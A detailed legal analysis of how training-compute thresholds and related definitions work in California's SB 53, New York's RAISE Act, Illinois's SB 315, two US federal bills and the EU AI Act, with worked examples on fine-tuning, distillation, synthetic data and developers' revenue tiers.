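Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require audits or ban the release of dangerous models. It keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the cost test. It also replaces the separate threshold for fine-tuning with a single total that includes compute from the original training and later modifications.

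### What the definition settles

Section 22757.11(i) of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by CounselStack, defines a frontier model in its first paragraph as a foundation model that "was trained using" more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Under the second paragraph, the count "shall include" computing for the "original training run" and for later changes that "the developer applies" to a "preceding foundation model". These changes are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications".

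Post-training compute therefore counts toward the threshold, so the developer in the earlier example, with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, has a frontier model.

A model's total also includes the compute used to train the earlier versions it was built on. Suppose a developer trains a first version with 6 × 10^25 operations, continues training it with 3 × 10^25 to make a second version, and adds 2 × 10^25 for a third. Only the third version, with a total of 11 × 10^25, is a frontier model. If the developer had trained that version from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations, it would be below the threshold.

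SB 1047 defined fine-tuning because it set different thresholds for fine-tuning and initial training. SB 53 does not define the term, but this matters less because operations from both stages count equally toward the total.

### What the count leaves open

The definition does not mention synthetic data. In the earlier example, a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations generating training text and 3.6 × 10^25 pre-training a model on it. The model is above the threshold only if the operations spent generating text count. They could count, because "shall include" may introduce examples rather than a complete list, and computing "for" a training run could cover preparing the data. But the narrower reading seems more natural, because every step listed in the definition involves training or modifying a model, and generating text for a later run does neither.

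Reinforcement learning is different because the model produces its attempts during training. Suppose this stage takes 3 × 10^25 operations: 2 × 10^25 to generate attempts, 5 × 10^24 to run a second model that grades them, and 5 × 10^24 to update the parameters. All of these operations are plausibly "for" reinforcement learning. A developer that counted only the updates would report a sixth of the total. It is less clear whether the developer should also count the operations used earlier to train the grading model.

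Abandoned runs raise a similar problem. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 4 × 10^25 operations, starts again from scratch and finishes a model with 7 × 10^25. The "original training run" of the finished model seems to be the second one, so the total is 7 × 10^25, although the developer has used 1.1 × 10^26. If the developer instead resumes from a copy saved after 3.5 × 10^25 operations and performs another 7 × 10^25, the finished model contains the results of the earlier work. The total is then 1.05 × 10^26, which is over the threshold.

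The word "material" is also undefined. It may apply only to the "other" modifications, so that all fine-tuning counts, or it may imply that trivial fine-tuning does not count either. The difference rarely determines whether a model crosses the threshold. Fine-tuning with 10^22 operations adds a ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it matters only if the model is already extremely close to the threshold or has gone through a great many small updates.

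Distillation leaves a larger gap. In the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) argues that a developer could train a large teacher model and distil it into a smaller student model that has frontier capabilities but falls outside the law. He suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total to prevent this.

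The developer would still have some duties under the law. If training the teacher took more than 10^26 operations, the company is a frontier developer, even if it never releases the teacher. It must report critical safety incidents involving the teacher, but it can release the student without the transparency report that the law requires for a frontier model. The law covers less when a different company trains the student on the teacher's outputs, because that company may have no frontier model at all.

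The teacher's original training could count if the developer distills it by deleting some of its parameters and training the rest to make the student, because the teacher is then arguably a "preceding foundation model".

### Fine-tuning another company's model

Suppose company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights, and company B fine-tunes it with 10^22. It is unclear whether B's total is 10^22 or slightly more than 2 × 10^26.

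Curl thinks the law seems to require the higher figure. The definition of a frontier model supports him, because it covers a model that "was trained" with enough compute and counts "the original training run", without specifying who did the training in either case. The words "the developer applies" limit only the later modifications. On this reading, B's version is a frontier model, and B has trained it by fine-tuning it. Curl quotes the law as covering "pre-training, fine-tuning". The enacted text does not use that wording, but "original training run" supports the same argument.

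The argument for the lower figure relies on the definition of a frontier developer in subdivision (h), which Curl does not discuss. A frontier developer must have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. B has used only 10^22 operations. On this reading, B's version can still be a frontier model, but B is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the law.

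A supporter of the cumulative reading could reply that subdivision (h) refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original training run, so B's use would include A's operations. But this makes the words "the person has used" nearly redundant, since anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically satisfy them. The clause also serves to cover a company that has started a large run but not finished it, though that purpose explains "intends to use" better than it explains "has used".

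The drafting history also supports counting only B's own operations. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July, prints amendments that added the sentence about later modifications without the words "the developer applies". At that stage, the definition of a covered developer also lacked the "has used, or intends to use" clause. The final law includes both phrases, which connect the compute to a particular company.

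The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a second hearing, on 11 September, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), supports the same reading. It describes a frontier developer as a person who has trained or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required to meet that threshold". A company can have access to compute without using it, but the description concerns the company's own resources. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model may have far less compute than the threshold requires.

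Other summaries do not settle the question. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) refers to modifications "applied to the model" without saying who applies them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the compute as cumulative but does not specify whose it is.

The text and history together favor the own-compute reading, though a court could decide otherwise. The table shows how the two readings treat company B.

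| Company A's operations | Company B's operations | B's status if only its own operations count | B's status if A's operations also count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| 9 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

The second row shows the main weakness of the own-compute reading. The final model was trained with 1.4 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company has any duties for it. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which sell applications built on AI models, could fine-tune open-weight models to offer abilities at or near the frontier with little oversight.

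The cumulative reading has the opposite problem, because it could cover companies that only fine-tune another developer's model. Curl's example is Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a Qwen model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning it for customer service. Airbnb might not know this had happened, because Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used. A downstream modifier can roughly estimate training compute with the formula C = 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, but only if the original developer publishes both numbers.

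Curl proposes counting compute cumulatively but limiting the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That definition would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. The proposal would require new legislation, because the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions.

It is also unclear whether company A must report a serious incident caused by B's version of its model as an incident involving one of A's own frontier models. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's rules on derivatives. In a joint letter reprinted in the September analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for a statement that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The words "the developer applies" partly meet this request, because A need not add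 B's operations to its own total.

### The foundation-model test

A model above 10^26 operations is a frontier model only if it is also a foundation model. This means it was trained on a broad data set, was designed for generality of output, and is adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. SB 53 sets no numerical threshold for any of these three conditions.

A model that only predicts the shapes of proteins would probably fail the second condition, whatever its training compute. A general model that a company has narrowed to one job is a less clear case. Airbnb could argue that a customer-service model is not designed for generality of output, even though it was built from a model that was. A regulator could answer that the model is still adaptable to many other tasks and that the company has only restricted how people use it.

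Unlike the executive order's definition, the test does not require any dangerous ability. Before training, it is easier to determine whether a model is designed for general use than whether it will have such an ability.

### The revenue test and the duties attached to it

As in New York's law, a large frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. Revenue from any business counts, so a large retailer that trained a frontier model would be in the higher tier even if it earned nothing from AI. Money raised from investors doesn't count, so a startup with only $100 million in revenue would not be in the higher tier even if it had raised $2 billion.

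| Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers |
| Publish basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
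| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments when releasing a new frontier model | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of risks from using frontier models internally | Large frontier developers |

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Critical safety incidents include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury.

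Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, so a company that breaks a promise in its framework breaks the law. The September analysis describes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large frontier developers but no equivalent penalty for smaller ones. Duties triggered by the compute threshold alone may therefore have weaker enforcement.

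The whistleblower rules depend less on a particular model's compute. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a critical safety incident in terms of foundation models, with no compute threshold. In testimony transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener confirmed that the protections cover smaller models. But the rules still apply to people who work for frontier developers. They seem to protect an employee who reports on a small model at a company that also has a frontier model, but not an employee of a company that has never trained one.

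### Why the cost test disappeared

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025. The group considered compute an imperfect basis for regulation and thought it might work best as a first filter that is easy to apply. It still preferred compute to monetary cost, because cost is hard to measure consistently across developers. SB 1047 had used average cloud prices to address that problem.

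Wiener added rules for frontier models to SB 53 the following month. According to a finding in the July text, the threshold of 10^26 operations captured only developers "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on foundation models. If so, a separate $100 million cost test would have excluded almost none of them. However, the first section's estimate of the compute cost for a model at the threshold is nearly $140 million.

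To avoid burdening smaller startups, the committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure the AI company Anthropic had recently proposed. The September amendments raised the threshold to $500 million and gave companies below it lighter duties instead of exempting them. Unlike under SB 1047, falling computing prices therefore do not take a model out of SB 53's scope.

The revenue test has also drawn criticism. The Working Group cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did, and because such thresholds could cover large companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. The trade groups quoted the Working Group against SB 53, arguing that the bill covered models above 10^26 operations only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. Their argument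 overlooks the bill's lighter duties for smaller frontier developers. A small company that builds a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations escapes those duties because of the compute threshold, not the revenue test.

Wiener told the committee that he did not want to place the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI. The July text also included a finding that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require more legislation.

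### What the legislature cut

The July version of SB 53 used training compute to determine which developers it covered, but not which of their models. A developer that had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations had to write a safety protocol for its foundation models generally, and explain which ones it excluded because they posed no material catastrophic risk. The September amendments limited most duties to models that exceed the threshold themselves.

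This change makes the gaps in the count more important. Under the July version, a developer with one model above the threshold would have had to consider a distilled student model in its safety protocol, even if the student took only 10^24 operations to train. Under the final law, the developer can leave the student out of its framework.

The legislature also removed annual independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. It dropped a requirement that developers publish their assessments of risks from internal use, and they instead send summaries to the state confidentially.

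The July version would also have required the Attorney General to update the definition of a covered developer by regulation from 2027. The definition could then have used a model's abilities or the developer's financial resources instead of compute. Covering less well-resourced developers or those well behind the frontier would still have required new legislation. The September amendments removed the Attorney General's power and instead required the Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations every year.

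### Guidance since January 2026

The California Department of Technology has begun that work. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited comments on the three definitions until 1 June 2026 and reproduces the legal wording, but does not explain how to count synthetic data or another company's training. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed none filed as of early August 2026.

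The department has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complicated that decision is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The first two criteria favour counting only the compute a company itself uses when it modifies someone else's model. The company can plan that compute, but it may have no reliable figure for the original training. Outsiders would have trouble verifying either total unless the companies published more about their training.

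## New York's RAISE Act and the laws and bills that follow California's wording

New York's RAISE Act has had two sets of definitions. The text Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 resembled SB 1047, with a cost test alongside the compute threshold, and had a separate rule for distilled models. The amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced those definitions with ones almost identical to SB 53's. Illinois then enacted nearly the same wording. Two federal texts also use most of it, but with changes that can alter a model's compute total.

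### Why there are two versions

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Hochul then negotiated changes with its sponsors. She signed it before those changes were in the text, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A later law, S8828 in the Senate and A9449 in the Assembly, made the changes by repealing the original article and replacing it with a new one.

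Many summaries still describe the December text. A summary is out of date if it includes a $100 million cost test, a rule for distilled models, or maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### The text signed in December 2025

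Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a developer could create a frontier model in either of two ways:

- training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million;
- applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, at a compute cost above $5 million for the new model.

As in SB 1047, the developer had to use average cloud prices at the start of training, but the cost covered only the "final training run". This seems to exclude experiments and abandoned runs, and it is unclear how it treats post-training. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, at a dollar per 10^18 operations. Together they cost $120 million, enough to meet the cost test. Pre-training accounts for $90 million and reinforcement learning for $30 million, so the model would not meet the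 test if "final training run" meant only one of them.

The duties fell on a "large developer", a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. For most companies the spending condition made no difference, because a model above 10^26 operations counted as a frontier model only if it cost more than $100 million by itself. The condition mattered for a company that had only distilled other companies' models. Such a company could train five student models at $20 million each without becoming a large developer, but would become one if it trained a sixth at the same cost.

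The December text covered only a person who "has trained" a frontier model, so a company partway through its first large training run had no duties yet. Under the same text, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the buyer became the large developer. The amended law has no such rule, and a company does not seem to become a frontier developer just by buying a finished frontier model.

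### What the distillation rule was meant to catch

The rule treated a student model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, so a company could not have avoided the law by keeping a large teacher private and releasing the student. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, the $5 million minimum corresponds to 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the main threshold.

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then spends $10 million distilling it into a student model, using 10^25 operations. Before deploying the student, the company would have had to write a safety protocol, record its tests and put safeguards in place. It could not have deployed the student if that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a hundred deaths from a biological weapon.

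The rule covered only some forms of distillation. It defined knowledge distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that include the desired answer, so the definition probably excluded reinforcement learning in which the larger model only grades the smaller one's attempts. It probably also excluded training a model as large as the one it learns from.

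A developer could also have avoided the rule by distilling twice. The rule applied only if the teacher itself met the 10^26 and $100 million tests, so a student trained on another student's outputs was not a frontier model. The cost limit also left a gap, because generating the teacher's outputs is arguably not part of the student's final training run. A developer that spent $4 million generating outputs and $3 million training on them could have reported a cost of $3 million.

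The rule did little about companies that distilled their competitors' models, since few would have spent more than $100 million on the resulting models. It would mainly have extended the largest developers' duties to their own smaller models. The December text addressed copying by others by requiring a large developer's safety protocol to describe how the developer would test whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that made critical harm more likely.

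### What the amendment kept and dropped

The amended text from the New York State Senate does not include distillation as a way for a model to be covered. It repeats California's clause on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and it covers developers who have only started training. The table compares the two versions, assuming a price of one dollar per 10^18 operations.

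| Case | December 2025 text | March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| A company is 10^25 operations into its first large run, which it plans to take to 2 × 10^26 | No duties yet | Frontier developer |
| A company finishes a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has $100 million in annual revenue | Large developer | Frontier developer, but not a large one |
| That company distils the model into a student with 10^25 operations | The student is a frontier model | The student is probably not a frontier model |
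| Another company, with no frontier model of its own, trains the same student on the model's outputs | The student is a frontier model, but its developer has no duties | The student is probably not a frontier model |
| A company trains a model only to predict protein shapes, with 2 × 10^26 operations | Frontier model | Probably not a frontier model, because it is not a foundation model |

The amended law therefore has the same gap for distilled models as SB 53. The company in the third row also does not have to report incidents that involve only the student, even if the student is nearly as capable as the teacher.

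Losing the distillation rule matters less than it would have under the December text because the amendment removed the ban on deploying dangerous models. Even with a distillation rule, the student model's developer would now mainly have to publish and report information. The amendment also dropped the requirement to test whether a model could help create another frontier model. A framework must now address protecting unreleased weights from theft, but it need not address preventing others from training on a model's outputs.

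New York's RAISE Act follows California's wording, so it is also unclear about synthetic data and about companies that fine-tune each other's models, but New York has a better way to resolve these uncertainties. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the law, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The office could plausibly explain how to count the operations used to generate training data. It probably could not change the 10^26 figure or restore the distillation rule, because the legislature put the definition in the statute. From 2028, the office must recommend any updates in an annual report.

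New York's law also has a narrower reach than California's. It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models, and it applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no express limit of this kind.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, large frontier developers do not have to publish a risk framework or hire auditors until 2028.

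The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model in the same words as California and New York, but its definition of a frontier developer is shorter. It covers anyone who trains a frontier model, or "initiates the training of" one, "using computing power" that meets the specifications in the frontier model definition. It leaves out the condition that the person "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power.

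The missing words could matter for a company that fine-tunes another developer's model. In California, "has used" gives such a company its best argument for counting only its own operations. An Illinois company that added only 10^22 operations could argue that it did not train the model "using" more than 10^26. But the specifications in the definition include the original training run, and Illinois's wording connects the computing power less clearly to the company.

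The words "intends to use" also make clear that California and New York cover a large run that has only just begun. Illinois probably does too, because "initiates the training of" would have little purpose if a developer had no duties until its run passed 10^26 operations. But a developer could more easily dispute this in Illinois, especially if it changed its plans during the run.

Illinois lawmakers briefly considered a rule for modified models. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, added two sentences to the definition of a frontier developer. One excluded the original developer if an unaffiliated person made a "modified or derivative version" of its frontier model. The other included the unaffiliated person if that person met the definition with respect to the new version. Two days later, Edly-Allen filed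 another amendment that deleted both sentences.

The deleted exclusion resembled what California's trade groups had requested for SB 53, but it was badly worded. Under a literal reading, a company could have stopped being a frontier developer as soon as a stranger fine-tuned its published model. The drafters more likely meant to exempt the company only from duties for the stranger's version. The sentence about the unaffiliated person would not have settled whose operations to count, because it referred back to the same definition. The deletion is therefore weak evidence of which reading lawmakers preferred, since they may have rejected the policy or only its wording.

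Illinois encourages, but does not require, frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their foundation models below the threshold, which could include a distilled student model.

### The federal draft and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft on 4 June. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the draft's safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026), as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Both texts use California's threshold and foundation-model test, and neither has a separate rule for distillation.

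| Feature | California SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Law; New York's takes effect 1 January 2027 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Discussion draft | Pending bill |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Later training counted | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" | Same | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "substantial modification" | Same as the June draft |
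| What the developer modifies | "A preceding foundation model" | Same | "Such model" | "A preceding foundation model" |
| Frontier developer | Has trained or started training a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough compute | Trains or starts training a frontier model using enough compute | Has trained or started training a frontier model, and had revenue above $50 million in the previous year | Has trained or started training a frontier model using enough compute |
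| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development |

The June draft counts the original training run "of such model" and the later changes that its developer "applies to such model". This wording is weaker than California's when a developer builds one version on another. In the earlier example, three successive versions use 6 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations. Under California's wording, the third version has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, because the earlier versions are preceding foundation models. Under the draft, the developer could call the third version a new model and claim a total of only 2 × 10^25. The July bill restored the words "a preceding foundation model", which makes that claim much harder to make.

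The July bill still has a different problem, because its definition of "substantial modification" poorly fits the clause that counts compute for any such modification. The bill defines the term as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary. Its examples are adding a feature, letting users fine-tune the model in a new way and releasing the model's weights, which involves no training.

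Suppose a developer takes a finished model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and continues its pre-training with another 4 × 10^25. In California, New York and Illinois, the extra pre-training is a material modification, and the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer could argue that the extra pre-training is neither fine-tuning nor a change in deployment, and report 7 × 10^25. A regulator could reply that the bill's count "includes" the listed stages but isn't limited to them. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications, and those criteria could resolve the dispute.

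The federal texts also divide companies differently. A startup with $40 million in annual revenue and a model above the threshold is a frontier developer in all three states and under the July bill, but not under the June draft. A startup with $100 million in annual revenue is not a large frontier developer in any of the states, but it would become one under the July bill after spending $1 billion on AI development within 36 months. That spending includes security and evaluation as well as training. The bill adds a tier of "very large" developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending over the same period. Licensed outside organisations would assess these developers' risk management.

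A retailer with $20 billion in annual revenue that spent $300 million on a single frontier model would be a large frontier developer under the state laws but not under the July bill. The bill therefore partly addresses the objection that a revenue test can impose heavy duties on companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose a threshold that covers the models presenting catastrophic risk and no others, taking more efficient algorithms into account. This requirement may conflict with the ban on lowering the threshold. If better algorithms made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as one trained with 10^26 is now, the threshold would have to fall to meet the requirement, and only Congress could lower it.

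The FRONTIER Act's obligations depend on compute, revenue and spending under the bill's definitions, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes them as depending on what a system can do. According to the article, the June draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it, and Trahan's office said it would cover the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

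Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills because as many as eight House committees would have had to consider a single bill. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, while the FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package, but Congress had not passed such a law by early December. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will control both chambers from January. A reintroduced bill may therefore follow Trahan's revisions more closely than the July text.

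## The EU AI Act: what counts toward cumulative training compute

California, New York and Illinois leave open whether the operations used to generate synthetic data count, and none of their current laws has a rule for distillation. The EU answers both questions, but only in guidelines that do not bind the companies concerned. The AI Act itself sets a numerical threshold and specifies that the count is "cumulative".

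### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose AI model is a model with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise. The threshold is still 10^25 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus.

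Article 51 does not explain what "cumulative" covers, but the Act's preamble gives more detail. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total includes computation used for anything a developer does "prior to deployment" to make the model more capable. The recital gives pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as examples, so other activities can count too.

The phrase "prior to deployment" is ambiguous when a provider keeps training a model after releasing it. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. On one reading of the recital, the count stops at the release, below the threshold of 10^25. Under the guidelines, the provider's later work is part of the same model and the provider should monitor compute throughout the model's life, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The two texts are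 consistent if each updated version has its own deployment and the count includes all training before it.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. It would do this through a delegated act, a legal instrument it adopts under powers in the original law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to an update, although an internal note listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

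### Which rules are binding

| Rule | Where it appears | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Article 51(2) | Binding |
| Provider's right to contest the classification | Article 52(2) | Binding |
| Pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning count | Recital 111 | Not binding by itself, but courts can use it to interpret Article 51 |
| Indicator of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models | Guidelines, section 2.1 | Not binding |
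| Detailed list of what counts and what does not | Guidelines, Annex A.1 | Not binding |
| Estimation methods and 30 percent error margin | Guidelines, Annex A.2 | Not binding |

A provider could challenge anything in the last three rows before the Court of Justice. A court might also reject the guidelines' exemptions. For example, the guidelines exempt the compute used to generate public synthetic data, but the recital includes synthetic data generation without that exception. The guidelines still matter a lot in practice because the Commission enforces these rules and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes.

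The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm bulletin, dates the guidelines to both 28 April 2026 and 18 July 2026. The later dates would suggest a revision, but the content the bulletin describes, including the 10^23 indicator, matches the 2025 text, and the Commission was still offering the 2025 documents for download in late August 2026. The bulletin's July date probably has the wrong year. The April date may come from an update to a web page, although nothing on the Commission's pages confirms this.

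### How a provider can rebut the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and it may learn this before training starts. The notification can include arguments that the model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will consider whether the arguments are substantial enough to call the presumption "manifestly" into question.

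The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider should submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe other features that affect capabilities, such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

This argument becomes easier to make at a given level of compute as the leading models advance, because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If a provider trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the leading models have used ten times as much, its model may be well behind them. The Commission also considers how far a model is above the threshold. The provider therefore has a better case than it would have had when 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP was close to the largest total in the industry. But if many models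 reach this position, rebuttals will no longer be exceptional, and raising the threshold would be simpler than deciding each case separately.

A provider can also argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities, but it can't base that argument on safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider has to keep assessing and mitigating.

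Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later based on other criteria. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition for classification.

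### The lower indicator and its narrower count

The 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose AI models applies only to models with certain kinds of output. The Commission includes language among these because it lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. A model trained only to play chess would not meet the criterion even at 10^24 FLOP. In exceptional cases, a model below 10^23 FLOP is still a general-purpose model if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

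The Commission's consultation draft proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its original examples came from academic groups and non-profits that trained them only for research. The higher figure still covers many models. The Stack reported around the time of publication that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it and another 126 that might be.

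For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define "training compute" more narrowly, as only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A provider assessing whether its model has systemic risk must use the wider, cumulative meaning. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to update a model's parameters and 4 × 10^22 to generate private training text. Only the first amount counts toward the lower indicator of 10^23, so the model falls below it, although its cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23. The Commission does not explain the difference, but it wanted a criterion that many small companies could check easily.

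It is less clear how reinforcement learning fits the narrower meaning. The parameter updates could not happen without the model's attempts, but the compute used to generate those attempts arguably does not contribute "directly" to the updates.

### What Annex A.1 counts

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. It considered a complete list of what counts unworkable because training methods vary widely and change quickly, but Annex A.1 covers several specific cases.

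**Parameter updates.** All compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts. This includes pre-training and the updates in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

**Private synthetic data.** A provider that trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible must count the forward passes that generated the data, including the data it discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count because the provider needed them to find those 10. Suppose a provider uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train a model and 5 × 10^24 to generate text, of which it keeps a tenth. Its total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. If it counted only the text it kept, the total would be 6.5 × 10^24.

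**Merged and reused weights.** Some developers combine models by averaging their weights, or start training from existing weights. The compute that produced those weights counts toward the new model's total. If a provider averages two models that it trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the new total is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the averaging itself takes almost no compute. The annex does not explain how to count compute when both models come from the same pre-training run. Counting the shared run once seems sensible, because the provider performed it only once.

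### What Annex A.1 leaves out

**Public synthetic data.** The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data does not count, because providers may be unable to distinguish such data from other public data. But the exemption applies no matter who generated the data, so it also covers a provider's own synthetic data, which the provider can identify. The provider in the earlier example could publish its synthetic text before training on it and claim a total of 6 × 10^24 instead of 1.1 × 10^25. Its competitors could then use the text too, which makes this less attractive.

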